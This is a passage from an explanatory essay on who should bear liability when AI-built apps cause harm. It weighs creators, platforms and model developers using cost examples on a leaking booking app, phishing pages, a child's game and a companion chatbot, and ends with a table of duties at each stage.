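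Removing the app is worth H − V to society, where H is the expected harm and V is the app's value to its creator. Removing it is worth L − P to the platform, where L is the platform's expected liability and P is the price the creator pays. The two are equal when L = H − V + P, which here is $50 − $30 + $10 = $30. The platform should pay for $30 of the $50 harm if the only aim is to give it the right incentive to look for such apps. Visitors would still be $20 short of full compensation, so the right amount of liability for preventing harm can differ from the amount needed to compensate victims.

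Charging more helps a platform deter harmful businesses only if those businesses value access less than safe ones do. A phisher who expects to steal thousands of dollars would pay far more than a hairdresser, so higher prices would drive the hairdresser away first. App-building platforms therefore have to find phishers by other means.

Hua and Spier find less need for platform liability where customers bear the harm themselves and can see how careful a platform is, because they will then avoid careless platforms. Anna can't do this if she doesn't know that Lovable built the booking app. They also describe a rival model by Yasui, in which platform liability weakens the incentive to earn a good reputation, because customers who expect compensation care less about safety. That effect is probably small for data leaks, since visitors can rarely judge an app's security anyway.

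The basic model fits phishing better than accidental leaks, because it assumes that businesses know whether they are harmful and that the platform only has to catch the harmful ones. The hairdresser doesn't know, and the platform's own AI wrote the fault. This seems to strengthen the case for platform liability, because the platform can avoid creating the problem. In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) go further and argue that economics does not justify a broad legal shield for platforms, since platforms have financial reasons to tolerate bad actors and can use automated monitoring.

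### The cost of one leak

An example with assumed numbers shows how the parties' precautions interact. Suppose a leak from a booking app would cost its users $10,000 and has a 2% chance of happening, so the expected harm is $200. The platform could spend $5 per app on a secure default that cuts the chance to 0.4%. The model developer could spend $20 per app on training that halves the remaining chance.

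| Precautions | Cost | Chance of a leak | Expected harm | Cost plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $200 | $200 |
| Model training only | $20 | 1% | $100 | $120 |
| Platform default only | $5 | 0.4% | $40 | $45 |
| Both | $25 | 0.2% | $20 | $45 |

The default costs $5 and saves $160. The training costs $20 and would save $100 on its own, but it saves only $20 once the default is in place, so adding it brings no net benefit. A court that judged each precaution separately might conclude that both companies had been careless, even though the default alone would have achieved nearly all the savings.

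Now suppose the creator has $500 in assets. They can't lose more than that, so their expected loss without any precautions is only 2% × $500 = $10. They might still pay $5 for the default if they understood it, because it would reduce their expected loss by $8. But they would not pay $50 for a professional check that removed the whole risk, even though the check would prevent $200 of expected harm.

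The contract can weaken the platform's incentive in the same way. If the platform could be liable only to the creator, for at most $300, the default would cost the platform $5 and save it $4.80, so leaving it out would be cheaper. Liability to the people whose data leaked would make the default clearly worth installing.

A platform that installs the default would also have to pay for the remaining $40 under strict liability, but not under a negligence rule, because it took reasonable care. Hua and Spier (2023), in *Platform Liability Rules*, find that both rules can motivate platforms to take efficient precautions. But strict liability would also lead the platform to charge more for risky apps. A hobbyist who valued an app at $30 might give it up if charged $40 for it. That would be a good result if the app's expected harm was $40, but a bad one if the app was a harmless game.

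The example leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- Training is mostly a fixed cost. The $20 could be $2 million divided among 100,000 apps. With a million apps it would be $2 each, and the training would be worth doing even after the default.
- Not every platform will install the default. Training in the model also protects apps built elsewhere and apps that creators later move to another host.
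- The two precautions may overlap. If training mainly prevents the same mistakes as the default, it will save less than $20.
- Creators lose more than money. A hairdresser whose customers stop trusting the salon has a stronger reason to be careful than $500 in assets suggests.
- Lawsuits are expensive and courts make mistakes. A closed default can also break honest apps.

Deliberate harm needs a separate calculation, because a phisher will look for a way around any precaution.

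### Four positions

Holding the creator responsible first respects their choices. The creator decides what an app is for, knows things about its users that no company does, and can keep the profit. Replit defends its division of tasks partly by arguing that the freedom to build anything leaves some decisions to the creator. If platforms had to answer for every app, they would probably refuse unusual requests from honest people. But this position depends on creators being able to understand the risk and pay for the damage, and often they can do neither.

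The main argument for holding the platform responsible first is that it can protect a million apps with one change to its defaults. The platform is also usually easier for a victim to find than an anonymous creator, and better able to pay. The main danger is that it will be too cautious. In Hua and Spier's model, a fully liable platform ignores what creators lose when it removes their work.

A duty on model developers could protect people when platforms are careless. A few developers supply the models behind very many apps, and the gap between GPT 5 and GPT 4.1 in the phishing tests suggests that their choices make a difference. But a developer rarely sees the published app or knows who may use a bank's logo. If it had to pay for every harmful use, it might refuse to help with login pages at all. It also can't control copies of an open-weight model that other people run.

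Under shared liability, a victim doesn't need to work out which company made the mistake. If the victim can recover the full amount from any responsible party, that party can then seek contributions from the others. This keeps victims from going unpaid while the companies blame each other, but it makes lawsuits more complicated. A fixed split can also weaken incentives. If three parties each paid a third of every loss, the platform would still install the $5 default, because its share of the saving would be $53, but it would skip a precaution that cost $60 and saved $160. Dividing the cost according to which precautions each party neglected would be better.

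### A child's game, a fake bank, a leak and a chatbot

Suppose the 10-year-old asks Build for a spookier forest and the model hangs an extremist group's flag in a cave. The creator-first position works poorly here, because the child did not ask for the flag, may not recognise it and cannot compensate anyone the flag harms. The platform-first position works much better, because Roblox chose the models, checks the game and can remove the flag everywhere. A duty on model developers would also fall partly on Roblox, which trained some of the models itself. Sharing liability with the child would add nothing useful.

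Roblox should therefore extend its rule about innocent prompts to games made with Build. It could take the game down without penalising the child, unless the saved prompts showed that the child had tried to get the flag. An adult who noticed the flag and published the game anyway would have a weaker excuse.

If an adult deliberately copies a bank's login page to defraud its customers, the creator is to blame, as the creator-first position holds. But holding only the creator liable may leave the victims with nothing, because phishers hide their identities and move money quickly. The platform should have to scan for obvious copies and act promptly on reports, and it should pay if it ignores a report and more people lose money. Making it pay for every well-disguised page would push it to block legitimate login forms. The developer can train its model to refuse obvious imitations, but it cannot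 determine whether a user has permission to copy a page. Liability should be shared only if the platform or the developer was also careless, and the phisher should still owe the full amount.

The case for holding the platform responsible is clearest with the leaking booking app, because on the assumed numbers the platform can prevent most of the harm for $5. A developer whose model often forgets access rules should tell app builders how often this happens, so that they know what to check. Liability should shift towards the hairdresser only for decisions they understood, such as confirming after a plain warning that strangers could read the customer list.

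Lovable's terms forbid customers on its standard plans from uploading government identifiers or payment card numbers, and make them responsible if they do. The rule is sensible, but a platform that can recognise a column of passport numbers should also block the upload. If the hairdresser later moves the code to another host, the platform should remain responsible for faults already in the code, but not for changes someone else makes afterwards.

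Responsibility for the chatbot is the hardest to assign. Suppose the 17-year-old's "supportive older friend" praises a classmate for skipping meals. OpenAI's rules for custom versions of ChatGPT make the person who builds one "solely responsible" for output based on their instructions. This is reasonable if the teenager told the character to encourage dieting. If the instructions only asked for a kind friend, the teenager could hardly have predicted the reply, and the model developer was better placed to prevent it by training the model to recognise signs of an eating disorder.

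The platform can also help, because it may know the classmate's age and can end or limit long conversations. But if the teenager runs the chatbot on an ordinary web host and connects it directly to a developer's model, the host may see nothing unusual. The model developer still processes every message and may be the only company able to detect the problem, which is a good reason not to let developers pass all responsibility to whoever uses their models. Shared liability fits this case best. The teenager's share should depend on the instructions they wrote, and each company's share on the warning signs it could see. If the chatbot runs on a downloaded model on the teenager's own computer, no company can intervene, so protection depends entirely on improvements made to the model before its release.

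### Duties at each stage

In this table, "practice" means at least one major company already does something or requires it by contract. "Law" means something is legally binding in at least one place. The proposals follow from the cases above.

| Stage | Party | Duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a model's release | Model developer | Document the model for companies that build on it | Law in the EU, with an exemption for most open-source models |
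| Before a model's release | Model developer | Publish how often the model writes insecure code | Proposal |
| Prompt and draft | Model developer | Train the model to refuse clear abuse | Practice, with uneven results |
| Prompt and draft | Platform | Filter prompts | Practice at Roblox and Lovable |
| Prompt and draft | Platform | Spare users whose innocent prompts produce forbidden results | Practice for Roblox's tools during play; proposal for Build and other platforms |
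| Prompt and draft | Creator | Tell the AI who should see which data | Practice, as advice from Replit |
| Publication | Platform | Create and test access rules for personal data | Proposal; Supabase already closes new tables by default |
| Publication | Platform | Verify creators who want to reach children | Practice at Roblox |
| Publication | Creator | Get a parent's consent before collecting data through a commercial app aimed at under-13s | Law in the US |
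| During use | Model developer | Ban customers who use its models for scams | Practice at OpenAI |
| During use | Platform | Accept reports of illegal material and give reasons for removals | Law in the EU |
| During use | Whoever offers a companion chatbot | Disclose that it is an AI and respond to talk of suicide | Law in New York and California |
| During use | Creator | Moderate what visitors post | Practice, required by OpenAI's *Understanding responsibilities for your ChatGPT Sites* |
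| After harm | Model developer | Cover business customers' intellectual property claims | Practice at Anthropic and OpenAI, with exclusions |
| After harm | Model developer | Pay towards injuries it could have prevented cheaply | Proposal |
| After harm | Platform | Repair a shared fault in every app it hosts | Practice at Base44 |
| After harm | Platform | Pay outsiders when it skipped a cheap precaution | Proposal as a general rule |
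| After harm | Creator | Pay for harm they caused deliberately | Law, but hard to enforce |
| After harm | Manufacturer, which could be the creator, the platform or both | Compensate people injured by defective software | Law in the EU for products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, once countries adopt it |
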